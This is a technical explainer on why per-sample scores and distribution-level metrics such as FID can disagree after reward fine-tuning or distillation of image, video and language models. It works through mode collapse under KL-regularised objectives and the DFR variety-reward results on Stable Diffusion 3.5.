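# When population-level and per-sample metrics disagree after fine-tuning: a sign of collapse or an artefact of measurement?

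## What do the two kinds of metric measure, and what counts as collapse?

After the main training run, developers usually train models that generate images, video or text further on chosen examples, on a reward, or on another model's outputs. This later training is commonly called post-training. Evaluators judge its effect with two kinds of score. One rates each output separately and averages the ratings, and the other compares a whole set of outputs with a reference set. The two scores can move in opposite directions. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, compared several ways of training the image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on a reward for drawing what the prompt asks for. One method raised the reward from 0.63 to 0.95 but reduced the average perceptual distance between two pictures for the same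 prompt from 0.30 to about 0.10, where zero would mean identical pictures.

Whether that is collapse depends on what each score measures, and on which of several quite different events one means by the word.

### Scores for one output, for one prompt and for a whole set

A per-instance metric scores each output separately and reports the mean. It never compares outputs with each other, so a hundred copies of one picture and a hundred different pictures get the same result if their mean scores are equal. A set-level metric evaluates several outputs for the same prompt together. A population-level metric compares a large set of outputs, usually from many prompts, with a reference distribution, which can be real data or the same model's outputs before post-training.

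| Modality | Per-instance | Set-level | Population-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | CLIP score, ImageReward, PSNR | mean pairwise distance, Vendi Score | FID, KID, precision and recall |
| Video | VBench dimensions, PSNR | mean pairwise distance, Vendi Score | FVD |
| Language | pass@1 | mean pairwise distance, Vendi Score, pass@k | distances between text statistics (less common) |

The CLIP score measures how well an image and a text match. The CLIP network turns each into a vector, and *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) takes the cosine between the two vectors, sets negative values to zero and multiplies the result by 2.5. The paper used this score to judge captions for a given image, and evaluators of image generators use the same comparison to judge images for a given prompt. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a model of human preference, also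 called ImageReward. Annotators ranked four to nine images for each of 8,878 prompts, which gave 136,892 pairs, and the network was trained to score the preferred image in each pair higher.

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, compares the largest possible pixel value with the mean squared error between an output and its correct version. Each output is therefore scored against its own known target, not against a distribution. *VBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2023) splits video quality into 16 separately scored dimensions, such as the consistency of the subject from frame to frame and the smoothness of motion. It includes Dynamic Degree, which measures how much movement a clip contains, because a completely static video can score well on the other temporal dimensions. Pass@1, used for problems with a checkable answer, is the chance that one sampled answer is correct.

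Per-instance and population-level scores can rank the same models very differently. Xu and colleagues ranked six image generators by human preference and found a rank correlation of 1.00 with ImageReward and 0.09 with FID, the most common population-level metric. The comparison is imperfect. The researchers did the ranking themselves, on the best of ten images per prompt, and they used prompts from real users, whereas the FID figures came from captions in the MS-COCO dataset. On those captions, ImageReward's correlation with the human ranking dropped to 0.77. Still, it is hard to attribute such a large gap to the prompts alone.

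Among set-level metrics, mean pairwise distance is the simplest: embed each output as a vector, take one minus the cosine similarity for every pair, and average. Passaro and colleagues use DreamSim, an image encoder trained to agree with human judgements of similarity, and show that the result equals the total variance of the normalised vectors. The Vendi Score of Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, estimates an effective number of distinct items. It starts from the matrix $K$ of similarities between $n$ outputs, takes the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K/n$, and computes

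$$\text{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big).$$

The Vendi Score is 1 if all $n$ outputs are identical and $n$ if all are completely dissimilar. It behaves differently from mean pairwise distance when variety is high. If a set consists of equal-sized groups, with outputs identical within each group and completely dissimilar between groups, the Vendi Score for two, four and eight groups is 2, 4 and 8, while the mean pairwise distance is 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. Going from eight groups to four therefore halves the Vendi Score but lowers the mean distance by only 0.125. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 diversity measures on simulated data and text, separately varying the number of categories in a set, how evenly the items are spread among them and how far apart they are. Mean pairwise distance, the most widely used measure, did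 worse than several alternatives on all three.

### The Fréchet distance and its relatives

FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, comes from Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. They passed real images and 50,000 generated ones through Inception-v3, a network trained to classify photographs, and recorded the activations of its last pooling layer, 2,048 numbers per image. They then summarised each set by its mean and covariance, as if both were Gaussian. With $m, C$ for the generated set and $m_w, C_w$ for the real one, the distance is

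$$d^2 = \lVert m - m_w \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\big(C + C_w - 2(C C_w)^{1/2}\big).$$

A lower FID means the outputs are closer to the reference. The mean term grows when the typical output moves, for instance when every picture becomes glossier. The covariance term grows when the spread of the outputs changes, or when features that used to vary together stop doing so. With a single feature, the covariance term reduces to $(\sigma - \sigma_w)^2$, the squared difference between the two standard deviations. If the reference has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, three different models score 0.25: one with the right mean but half the spread, which has lost variety; one with the right spread whose mean has moved by 0.5; and one with the right mean but a spread of 1.5, which is too varied. More generally, *What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) points out that exchanging the two samples leaves FID unchanged,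 so FID can't show whether the outputs are too narrow or too wide.

The same holds for KID, the Kernel Inception Distance, which Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Demystifying MMD GANs* as an alternative to FID on the same features. KID does not assume that the features are Gaussian. It averages a similarity function, $k(x,y) = (x^{\top}y/d + 1)^3$ for features of dimension $d$, over pairs within each set, adds the two averages, and subtracts twice the average over pairs across the two sets. Because the function is cubic, KID compares skewness as well as mean and variance. Its estimate is also unbiased in small samples, unlike FID's. But KID does not compare moments above the third, so *The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells* (2026) warns that a low KID need not mean that the outputs cover the whole reference distribution.

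In *Towards Accurate Generative Models of Video*, Unterthiner, Marinier and colleagues (2018) kept Heusel's formula but changed the encoder to suit video. Their Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) uses features from I3D, a network trained to recognise human actions in clips, so the order of frames can affect the score.

Precision and recall replace the single number with two. In *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019) embed 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images with an image classifier. They draw a sphere around each real image, reaching to its third-nearest real neighbour, and use the union of these spheres to approximate the region that real images occupy. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside this region. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside the region built the same way from the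 generated images. High precision means the samples are realistic, and high recall means the generator covers most of the variety in the real images.

They tried this on four versions of StyleGAN, a generator of faces. One version, restricted to stay close to its average output, produced good but very similar faces and had high precision and low recall. Another produced varied but almost uniformly poor faces, and had high recall but low precision. Its FID was about the same as that of a version that produced good faces with somewhat less variety. In a second test, on the generator BigGAN, recall for lemons and broccoli was very low although FID was good. Pictures of lemons differ little to begin with, so missing much of their variation worsens FID only slightly.

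### Three kinds of post-training

Supervised fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A language model learns to predict the tokens of example answers, and an image model learns to reproduce selected pictures. When fine-tuning works, the outputs move towards the new examples and away from what the model produced before, so choosing what a metric should compare them with takes particular care.

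Reward fine-tuning has no target outputs. The model generates, a scoring function rates the results, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. In the usual form, which Passaro and colleagues set out, the objective is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times a divergence from the original model, and the ideal solution reweights the original distribution:

$$p^*(x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x)/\beta\big).$$

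A smaller $\beta$ gives the reward more influence and lets the model move further from its starting point. ReFL, an early method for images by Xu and colleagues, backpropagates the gradient of ImageReward through one randomly chosen late step of the process that turns noise into a picture. It also includes the original training loss to slow overfitting.

Distillation trains a student model to reproduce what a teacher does, often in far fewer steps. *Dynamic-in-Few-Step* (2026) describes a distilled version of the video model Wan-1.3B that runs almost 28 times as fast as its 50-step teacher and reaches a VBench total of 83.62. The teacher's outputs are the natural reference here, but the VBench total summarizes per-video scores and does not measure whether the student's videos are as varied as the teacher's.

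### Four outcomes that go by the name of collapse

Any of these procedures can end in what some people would call collapse, but the word covers at least four different events. The definitions above imply a different pattern of scores for each.

| Outcome | Per-instance mean | Variety per prompt | Precision | Recall | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of variety | steady or up | down | steady or up | down | up |
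| Drift without loss of variety | either way | steady | steady or down | steady or down | up |
| Overfitting | up on familiar prompts, down on new ones | often down | high against the fine-tuning set | high against the fine-tuning set, lower against unseen data | down against the fine-tuning set, up against unseen data |
| Damage to quality | down | steady or up | down | steady or up | up |

Loss of variety is mode collapse in the proper sense. Heusel and colleagues describe it as large masses of probability landing on a few modes that cover only small regions. The surviving samples are still meaningful, so per-sample scores need not fall. *Scalable Single-Cell Gene Expression Generation with Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the textbook signature as high precision with low recall. In practice, collapse can occur without this signature in two ways. First, recall depends on whether the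 generator reaches a region at all and hardly on how often, so a model that produces one kind of picture 99 per cent of the time can still have reasonably high recall. Second, variety can disappear within each prompt while the pooled set looks unchanged. If a model always produces the same randomly chosen picture for a given caption, an evaluation that draws one image per caption would miss this, because the captions themselves supply the variety. Passaro and colleagues avoid this problem by computing the Fréchet distance separately for each prompt, on 64 images.

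Drift without loss of variety shifts the whole distribution of outputs. For example, every image becomes brighter or every answer longer, but the outputs differ from one another as much as before. This raises FID mainly through its mean term, and lowers precision and recall only if the outputs leave the region that the reference occupies. The developer may have wanted this drift, in which case FID rose because the fine-tuning worked as intended.

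When a model overfits, its scores depend on which data serve as the reference. A model that reproduced its fine-tuning set exactly would get a precision and recall of 1 and an FID of 0 against that set. *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) constructs a "generator" that outputs only the two training examples farthest apart. The sphere around each reaches the other, and together the spheres cover practically all the data, so precision and recall are both 1. This works only with a sample of two, because with thousands of repeats of the same two points the spheres would shrink to nothing, but copying the whole training set gives the same scores without that restriction. *M3-Score* (2026), an evaluation scheme for generated radiology images, therefore treats memorisation as a separate axis from fidelity and coverage. Detecting memorisation requires a comparison with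 data held out from training.

A simple loss of quality is the easiest to recognise because the per-sample scores fall too. It can raise measured variety, since damaged images differ from one another in many ways. The poor but varied StyleGAN faces are an example of why Friedman and Dieng recommend using the Vendi Score alongside a quality metric.

A fifth usage, "model collapse", comes from another literature. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) use the term for the progressive loss of variance when successive generations of models train on their predecessors' outputs. The end state resembles mode collapse, but it results from this repeated training rather than from a single round of post-training.

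### Why pass@k is not an FID for language models

In studies of language models, pass@k often plays the role that FID plays in studies of images, as the metric that may get worse while the average answer gets better. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a problem is correct. It relies on a checker that marks each answer right or wrong, whereas FID measures the distance between two distributions.

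A model that writes the same correct proof word for word every time has a pass@k of 1 on that problem for every $k$, even though its answers have no variety. Pass@k also stays the same if the style of a model's answers drifts but their chance of being correct does not change. When pass@k falls at large $k$, the model has become less likely to reach any correct answer on some of the problems. This loss of coverage is measured only over correct solutions, so it is weak evidence about the rest of what the model writes.

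The nearest equivalent of pass@k for images would be the best ImageReward among $k$ pictures for a prompt. A counterpart of FID for text would compare the statistics of generated text with those of a reference corpus. Heusel and colleagues did this in the paper that introduced FID, where they measured the divergence between the frequencies of four- and six-character sequences in generated and real text.

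## Why can the average sample improve while the distribution gets worse?

Suppose an image model answers the prompt "a lighthouse" with a photograph half the time and a watercolour the other half, and a reward model scores every photograph 1.0 and every watercolour 0.9. The mean reward is 0.95. Shifting one percentage point of the outputs from watercolours to photographs raises the mean by 0.001, however few watercolours remain, so the mean reaches its maximum of 1.0 when the model produces only photographs.

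The same holds for any score that rates one output at a time. If the model produces output $x$ with probability $p(x)$, its average score is

$$\mathbb{E}_p[r] = \sum_x p(x)\, r(x),$$

which is linear in $p$: mixing the outputs of two models in equal parts gives exactly the mean of their two scores. A weighted average can't exceed its largest term, so no model beats one that always gives the single best output. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, state this as a lemma for image models. Earlier work had blamed faulty reward functions when fine-tuned models repeated themselves. On Jena and colleagues' argument, a better reward function only changes which picture wins. The lemma does need a single winner, though. If several outputs tie for the top score, every mixture of them does equally well.

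Unlike mean reward, the distance between two distributions is not an average over samples. Suppose a single image feature is +1 for photographs and −1 for watercolours, and the reference is the original model's output, which is half of each and so has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A model that makes only photographs has mean 1 and standard deviation 0, so its Fréchet distance from the reference is 1 + 1 = 2. A model that makes only watercolours is also at distance 2. An equal mixture of the two models' outputs has distance 0, but its mean reward is 0.95, the average of their rewards of 1.0 and 0.9.

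Passaro and colleagues use the convexity of the Fréchet distance, which means that a mixture is never further from the reference than its components are on average. A fixed score for each picture can't replace such a distance, because the value of one more watercolour depends on how many the model already makes. They therefore have to recompute the variety term in their reward as the model changes. A picture gets a lower reward the more it resembles the model's average output for that prompt.

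### The optimum under a KL penalty

In reward fine-tuning, the penalty for moving away from the original model is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$, which is zero only if the two distributions are identical. For a model with output distribution $q$, the objective becomes

$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}_q[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}).$$

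Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof that the maximum is the reweighted original distribution, $p^*(x) = p_{\text{ref}}(x)\exp(r(x)/\beta)/Z$, where the constant $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this into the definition of the divergence gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*) = \log Z - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_q[r] + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}) = \log Z - \frac{1}{\beta}J(q),$$

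and therefore $J(q) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*)$. Only the last term depends on $q$. The objective is highest when that term is zero, which happens only at $q = p^*$.

For any two outputs $a$ and $b$, the constant $Z$ cancels from the ratio of their probabilities:

$$\frac{p^*(a)}{p^*(b)} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(a)}{p_{\text{ref}}(b)}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}\Big).$$

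In the lighthouse example with $\beta = 0.05$, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of a photograph by $e^2$, or about 7.4. The table gives the results for several settings. The effective number of kinds is the exponential of the entropy of the two shares.

| Setting | Share of photographs | Mean reward | Effective number of kinds | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 0.950 | 2.00 | 0 |
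| β = 1 | 52.5% | 0.952 | 2.00 | 0.002 |
| β = 0.05 | 88.1% | 0.988 | 1.44 | 0.70 |
| β = 0.01 | 99.995% | 1.000 | 1.0005 | 1.97 |
| Equal rewards, any β | 50% | unchanged | 2.00 | 0 |

With unequal rewards, every row after the first shows a sign reversal, in which average quality rises while the Fréchet distance gets worse. Most of the gain in mean reward comes early. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.01 adds only 0.012 to the mean but reduces watercolours to about one in 22,000 pictures. The reward gap need not reflect a real difference in quality. A gap of 0.02 at $\beta = 0.01$ has the same effect as a gap of 0.1 at $\beta = 0.05$, so a slight bias in the reward model towards photographs would be enough to make watercolours rare.

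### Is loss of variety the correct solution?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue from this ratio that the usual objective leads to a loss of variety even with unlimited computing power and perfect optimisation. They distinguish two cases. If rewards differ, a small $\beta$ turns a modest reward gap into an enormous difference in probability. With $\beta = 0.001$, which they describe as a common setting, a gap of 0.1 makes the better output more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other, assuming that the original model produced both equally often. If rewards are equal, as when a checker gives 1 to every correct answer, the exponential factor is 1 and the original ratio is unchanged for any $\beta$. For example, a correct solution that the original model wrote a ninth as often as another correct one remains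 a ninth as likely.

Only the case of unequal rewards involves a loss of variety. GX-Chen and colleagues call a solution multimodal if all high-reward outputs have high probability, so an optimum that keeps the original model's uneven probabilities does not meet their definition. But the variety among the model's correct answers would be the same before and after post-training.

When two outputs differ in both reward and starting probability, $\beta$ determines which difference matters more. GX-Chen and colleagues simulated a common output with reward 0.75 and log-probability −4.05 under the original model, and a rarer one with reward 1.0 and log-probability −5.95. The formula predicts that the preferred output changes at $\beta = 0.25/1.90 \approx 0.13$. In the simulation, it changed between 0.15 and 0.10.

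They also trained a real language model, the small open model Qwen2.5-3B, to write 1 or 2 at random, and rewarded both equally. Across a range of $\beta$ values and random seeds, all but one of the runs with the ordinary KL penalty ended up writing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the original model already favoured. At the objective's optimum, the two answers should have kept their original ratio. Unless the original model almost never wrote 2, that optimum can't explain the result, and the cause must be how training moves towards the optimum.

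As a remedy, GX-Chen and colleagues also gave good but rare outputs a bonus just large enough to cancel the original model's preference. With the bonus, many runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often. The results on open-ended chat were less clear. A standard method raised another small model's training reward from 10.94 to 15.56, while a measure of how much answers differed in meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.192 and one of varied wording rose. Two versions with the bonus reached nearly the same reward and produced more functionally distinct answers than the standard method (4.14 and 4.62 on average, against 3.88), but their answers differed in meaning no more than the standard method's.

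### How small advantages grow during training

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, describe the path of training itself. GRPO is a widely used reinforcement-learning method that samples several outputs for a prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. Liu and colleagues treat the model's output as a mixture of modes, for example different compositions or styles, with weights $w_k$ and average rewards $\bar r_k$. Under training on expected reward, they write, the weights follow the replicator equation, familiar from evolutionary biology:

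$$\frac{dw_k}{dt} = w_k\Big(\bar r_k - \sum_j w_j \bar r_j\Big).$$

A mode grows if its reward is above the current average. As the better modes grow, that average rises, so modes that used to grow begin to shrink. In the end, only the mode with the highest reward remains.

The equation also implies that the logarithm of the ratio between two weights changes at the constant rate $\bar r_1 - \bar r_2$, so after time $t$ the ratio has grown by a factor of $\exp\big((\bar r_1 - \bar r_2)\,t\big)$. The optimum under the KL penalty has the same factor, with $1/\beta$ in place of $t$. Stopping at $t = 20$ therefore gives the lighthouse model the same 88 per cent photographs as full training with $\beta = 0.05$. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure towards collapse to the expected reward itself, with the KL penalty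 as a counterweight that developers must tune. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that each outcome's final probability is proportional to its reward. For the lighthouse, that would mean about 53 per cent photographs and 47 per cent watercolours.

The replicator equation is an idealisation that keeps the ratio between equally rewarded modes fixed, whereas ordinary gradient ascent can change it. In the simplest case, a model keeps one adjustable number per answer and uses a softmax to exponentiate and normalise these numbers into probabilities. Gradient ascent then raises the number for answer $k$ at the rate $p_k(r_k - J)$, where $J$ is now the mean reward. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 40 and 20 per cent and everything else is wrong. The rates are 0.16 and 0.08, so the gap between the more common answer and the other keeps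 growing for as long as the model makes mistakes. A language model is far more complicated, but the calculation fits the drift towards 1 in the experiment with Qwen.

Dymetman's paper is mainly about rewards of 0 or 1. With such rewards, every model that always answers correctly has a mean reward of 1, whether it gives the same answer each time or spreads its probability over thousands. The KL penalty distinguishes between these models. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the original model with its wrong answers removed and the ratios among its correct ones unchanged. Of all distributions that are always correct, this one is closest to the original.

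Real models may be unable to represent the filtered model. Dymetman illustrates the problem with sequences of three tokens drawn from a vocabulary of three, where a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 sequences qualify, and the original model produces one of them about 35 per cent of the time. The trained model chooses the last token based only on the middle one, so it can't match the last token to the first directly. At $\beta = 0.2$ it put 97 per cent of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it can produce by copying the previous token. At $\beta = 0.1$ it put 97 per cent on 000 alone. The model of this form that best covers the filtered model, by a measure that heavily penalises omissions, was correct only about 39 per cent of the time, so keeping the full variety would have meant losing most of the gain in accuracy.

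The model's limited form explains why it could not keep all nine sequences, but not why it kept only one. A model of this form can be fully correct while using three sequences, one for each middle token. Such a model is closer to the original than one that only writes 000, so it also scores higher on the penalised objective. The path of training must therefore again be responsible for the collapse to one sequence. Dymetman removed the restriction so that the model could represent the filtered model exactly, and found that gradient ascent at small $\beta$ still collapsed.

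Researchers disagree about how much of this the divergence causes. By the identity above, maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*)$, the "reverse" KL, which averages over the trained model's own outputs. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) argue in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* that this divergence drives a model onto a small part of the target even when the target is diverse. GX-Chen and colleagues respond to the general form of this view. They say it holds for inflexible models, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks, but that a flexible model that reaches the global optimum will match both peaks. Both can be right, because the result depends on whether training reaches that optimum. A model with three billion parameters can surely represent a choice between 1 and 2, but it still lost one of them.

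### Why distillation does not recover a dropped mode

Distillation may involve no reward, but a common form of it, Distribution Matching Distillation, also trains the student to minimise the reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{student}}\,\|\,p_{\text{teacher}})$. *TMPO* (2026) compares the two directions of KL term by term. If the student gives an output probability zero, that output contributes zero to the reverse KL, however common it is in the teacher. The forward KL averages over the teacher's outputs, so omitting an output the teacher can produce makes the divergence infinite.

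That does not make the whole loss zero. Suppose the teacher produces two well-separated modes equally often and the student produces only one of them. The student's density on that mode is twice the teacher's, so the reverse KL equals $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The loss does register the missing mode, but its gradient does not. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Forcing Distillation*, give the update, in which each generated sample moves according to

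$$\nabla_x \log p_{\text{student}}(x) - \nabla_x \log p_{\text{teacher}}(x).$$

On the surviving mode, the two log-densities differ by the constant $\log 2$, so the gradient of their difference is zero. On the missing mode, the student generates no samples at which to compute the difference. The student therefore does not change. To fix this, Chen and colleagues add real videos to the update, which supplies information about regions where the student no longer generates samples.

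In practice the gradient is seldom exactly zero, because the method adds noise to the samples before comparing them. Heavy noise makes separate modes overlap, so a sample from one mode can carry some information about the other. *Training Neural Samplers with Reverse Diffusive KL Divergence* (2024) examines this for a single bell curve fitted to two narrow peaks at −3 and 3. With little noise the fit favours one peak, but comparing noised distributions moves it towards covering both. Noise reduces the problem without removing it, and Chen and colleagues still describe a substantial drop in variety when developers distil large video models this way.

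### A disagreement that is forced without collapse

The two kinds of score can also conflict when no mode has displaced another. This happens when each output has one true target but the input does not fully determine it, as in sharpening a blurred photograph. In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2017) compare the average error against the true image with the distance between the distribution of restored images and that of real ones. They prove that as the permitted error grows, the best achievable match between the distributions improves or stays the same. This holds for every measure of error, including those computed on the features of a neural network.

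If a target is +1 or −1 with equal chance and the input doesn't help predict which, always predicting 0 gives a squared error of 1 every time. This is the lowest possible average, but 0 never occurs among the targets. Guessing +1 or −1 with equal chance reproduces the target distribution exactly, but half the guesses are correct and half are off by 2, so the average squared error is 2. Guessing +0.5 or −0.5 with equal chance gives an average squared error of 1.25. The Fréchet distance, measured on the values themselves, is 1 for always predicting 0, 0.25 for guessing ±0.5 and 0 for guessing ±1.

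Blau and Michaeli show that matching the true distribution never requires more than twice the minimum squared error. Drawing each answer from the distribution of possible targets given the input always achieves the match, at exactly twice the minimum error, which lowers PSNR by about 3 decibels. Fine-tuning that moved a model from predicting the mean target for each input to sampling in this way would therefore worsen its PSNR while making its output distribution match the true one.

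The constant prediction has no spread, so a measure of variety would detect it. Its value, 0, is the average of the modes and the best answer under squared error. This isn't mode collapse in the usual sense, because 0 is not one of the modes. In image restoration, the equivalent is blur. The outputs still differ from one photograph to the next, but each is smoother than a real photograph.

Optimising for other measures of error can remove a mode entirely. Blau and Michaeli consider targets of −1, 0 and 1 observed through random noise, with a score that counts only exact hits. The best strategy is to guess the most probable value. If −1 and 1 are each more than about 1.65 times as common as 0, this means never guessing 0, even though 0 can make up as much as 23 per cent of the targets.

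A model faces this trade-off only when it is close to the limit. Blau and Michaeli plotted 16 methods for enlarging images and found that, near the limit, methods with lower error produced less natural pictures, while methods further away could improve both. The theorem also covers only scores such as PSNR, which compare an output with its own target, so it doesn't apply to ImageReward, where many different pictures can be equally good answers to a prompt.

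### What follows from a disagreement

If post-training left the output distribution exactly as it was, neither score would change, apart from sampling noise. A real disagreement therefore shows that the distribution has moved. But successful post-training has to move it too, and for rewards of 0 or 1 Dymetman's formulas give the least possible movement. Raising the share of correct answers from $A$ to $\mu$ requires a KL divergence from the original model of at least

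$$\mu\log\frac{\mu}{A} + (1-\mu)\log\frac{1-\mu}{1-A}.$$

Raising a model's accuracy from 50 to 90 per cent requires a KL divergence from the original model of at least 0.37 nats, and raising it to 100 per cent requires at least 0.69. When evaluators use the original model's own outputs as the reference, the population-level distance starts at zero and can only rise, so every improvement that changes the measured features makes the population-level and per-sample metrics disagree.

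The size of the distance also doesn't show how the distribution changed. If the watercolours in the lighthouse example were badly blurred photographs that also scored 0.9 and sat at the same point on the feature, every figure in the table would stay the same, including the fall in the effective number of kinds from 2 to 1.44, but the model would have lost only its failures. A shift of the whole distribution can also produce the same Fréchet distance without changing the variety. A higher average score and a worse distance can occur together in all of these cases, so they aren't enough to show that variety was lost.

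## What happens to image models trained on a reward or distilled to few steps?

Several research groups have directly measured the variety of image models' outputs before and after post-training. In most of their experiments, the average score rose and variety fell sharply. How far variety fell depended on the training method, even among models with the same final reward.

### Comparing models at the same reward

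The most careful comparison comes from Passaro and colleagues, who trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, an automatic test of whether a picture contains the requested objects with the right attributes and positions. The original model scores 0.63. A model tends to lose more variety as its reward rises, so comparing methods after a fixed number of steps would favour slow ones. Passaro and colleagues therefore compare models at matched reward, scoring each of their runs on the test prompts every ten steps and evaluating the first checkpoint that reaches 0.95. They repeat these runs with three random seeds and accept a configuration only if all three reach that score. They report a single run for each of several rival methods.

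Each model then generates 64 pictures for each of 256 prompts. Variety is the mean pairwise DreamSim distance among the 64 pictures for a prompt, and drift is the Fréchet distance between those pictures and 64 that the original model made for the same prompt. Both figures are averages over the prompts.

| Model, at a GenEval score of about 0.95 | DreamSim variety | Fréchet distance from the original |
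|---|---|---|
| Original model (GenEval 0.63) | 0.302 | – |
| AWM | 0.095 | 158.9 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.109 | 144.4 |
| RSM | 0.142 | 132.8 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.155 | 114.3 |
| RAM, β = 1 | 0.163 | 132.9 |
| RAM, β = 3 | 0.184 | 113.2 |
| RAM with DFR, Fréchet version | 0.199 | 111.0 |
| RAM with DFR, MMD version | 0.200 | 111.2 |
| RAM with DFR, DreamSim version | 0.218 | 114.6 |

The first six tuned models come from existing reinforcement-learning methods, and DFR is the remedy that Passaro and colleagues propose. Those six models lost between 39 and 69 per cent of the original variety, and the loss spread beyond the prompts the reward targeted. On DrawBench, a general set of prompts, variety was 0.274 for the original model and between 0.132 and 0.214 for the six. A second reward, for drawing legible text, had a narrower effect. RAM with β = 5 reduced variety from 0.258 to 0.192 on prompts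 that ask for text, but only from 0.274 to 0.252 on DrawBench.

Passaro and colleagues also report ImageReward and PickScore, another model of human preference, but don't treat either as evidence about variety because both are per-instance metrics. In the RAM runs with β = 1, for example, average ImageReward rose from 0.84 to 1.12 in the first 30 steps while DreamSim variety fell from 0.302 to 0.179. ImageReward later climbed to about 1.2, and variety settled near 0.16. A version of DiffusionNFT trained on several preference rewards as well as GenEval had the highest ImageReward of all, 1.48, and a variety of only 0.102.

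### What the drift figures can show

The Fréchet distances in the table are far larger than ordinary FID values, and Passaro and colleagues note that they are meaningful only relative to one another. Inception-v3 gives 2,048 numbers per picture, but 64 pictures can vary around their mean in at most 63 independent directions, so the estimated covariance is zero in all the others. Even two sets of 64 pictures from the same model would vary in partly different directions, so the measured distance between them would be above zero.

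The error can even favour collapse. Suppose, as an extreme case, that features varied equally and independently in all 2,048 directions. Two independent sets of 64 pictures from the original model would then be about 1.7 times that model's total variance apart. A model whose every output had exactly the average features would be only about 1.0 times the variance from the reference, so it would score as closer to the original than a second set of the original's own pictures. Real features vary mostly in far fewer directions, which makes the effect smaller, but a distance based on 64 pictures still can't be used to measure lost variety.

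The results tables leave the original model's drift blank, so it is unclear how much of a distance of 111 is due to fine-tuning. Every model starts from the same 64 noise patterns, so comparing the original model with itself would give zero. A useful baseline would compare two sets of pictures from the original model, the second made from new noise patterns. Passaro and colleagues computed a distance between two halves of 28,800 reference pictures, but used it only to scale one of their training rewards.

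Comparisons between models are more informative, and they show that drift and variety can change independently. Flow-GRPO and the DreamSim version of DFR have almost the same Fréchet distance, 114.3 and 114.6, but the DFR model has 40 per cent more variety. In the experiment with legible text, the DreamSim version had a Fréchet distance of 99 on DrawBench and a variety of 0.281, slightly above the original model's 0.274. Without measuring variety directly, one might have mistaken that distance for a sign of collapse.

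### Adding variety to the reward

DFR, short for Distributional Functional Rewards, is the method behind the variety bonus described earlier, which changes as the model does. In the MMD version, named after the maximum mean discrepancy on which KID is also based, the bonus for picture $x$ is

$$r_{\text{MMD}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p}\big[\rho(x,x')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{ref}}}\big[\rho(x,y)\big],$$

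where $p$ is the current model, $p_{\text{ref}}$ the original one and $\rho$ a power of the distance between two pictures. The first term favours pictures unlike the model's other outputs. The second penalises pictures unlike those of the original model.

In the lighthouse example, suppose the model makes 88 per cent photographs where the original made half, and let $\rho$ be 0 for two pictures of the same kind and 1 otherwise. A photograph gets a bonus of 0.12 − 0.5 = −0.38 and a watercolour gets 0.88 − 0.5 = +0.38. Both bonuses shrink to zero as the shares become equal. If β is 0.05 and the bonus has a weight of 0.1, the optimal share of photographs falls from 88 per cent to about 74 per cent.

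The MMD version measures distances in the image model's own compressed representation, so it needs no separate encoder. The Fréchet version penalises shifts in the mean and covariance of encoder features. The DreamSim version only rewards dissimilarity between images and does not pull the model back towards the original, which is consistent with its high variety and its failure to reduce drift.

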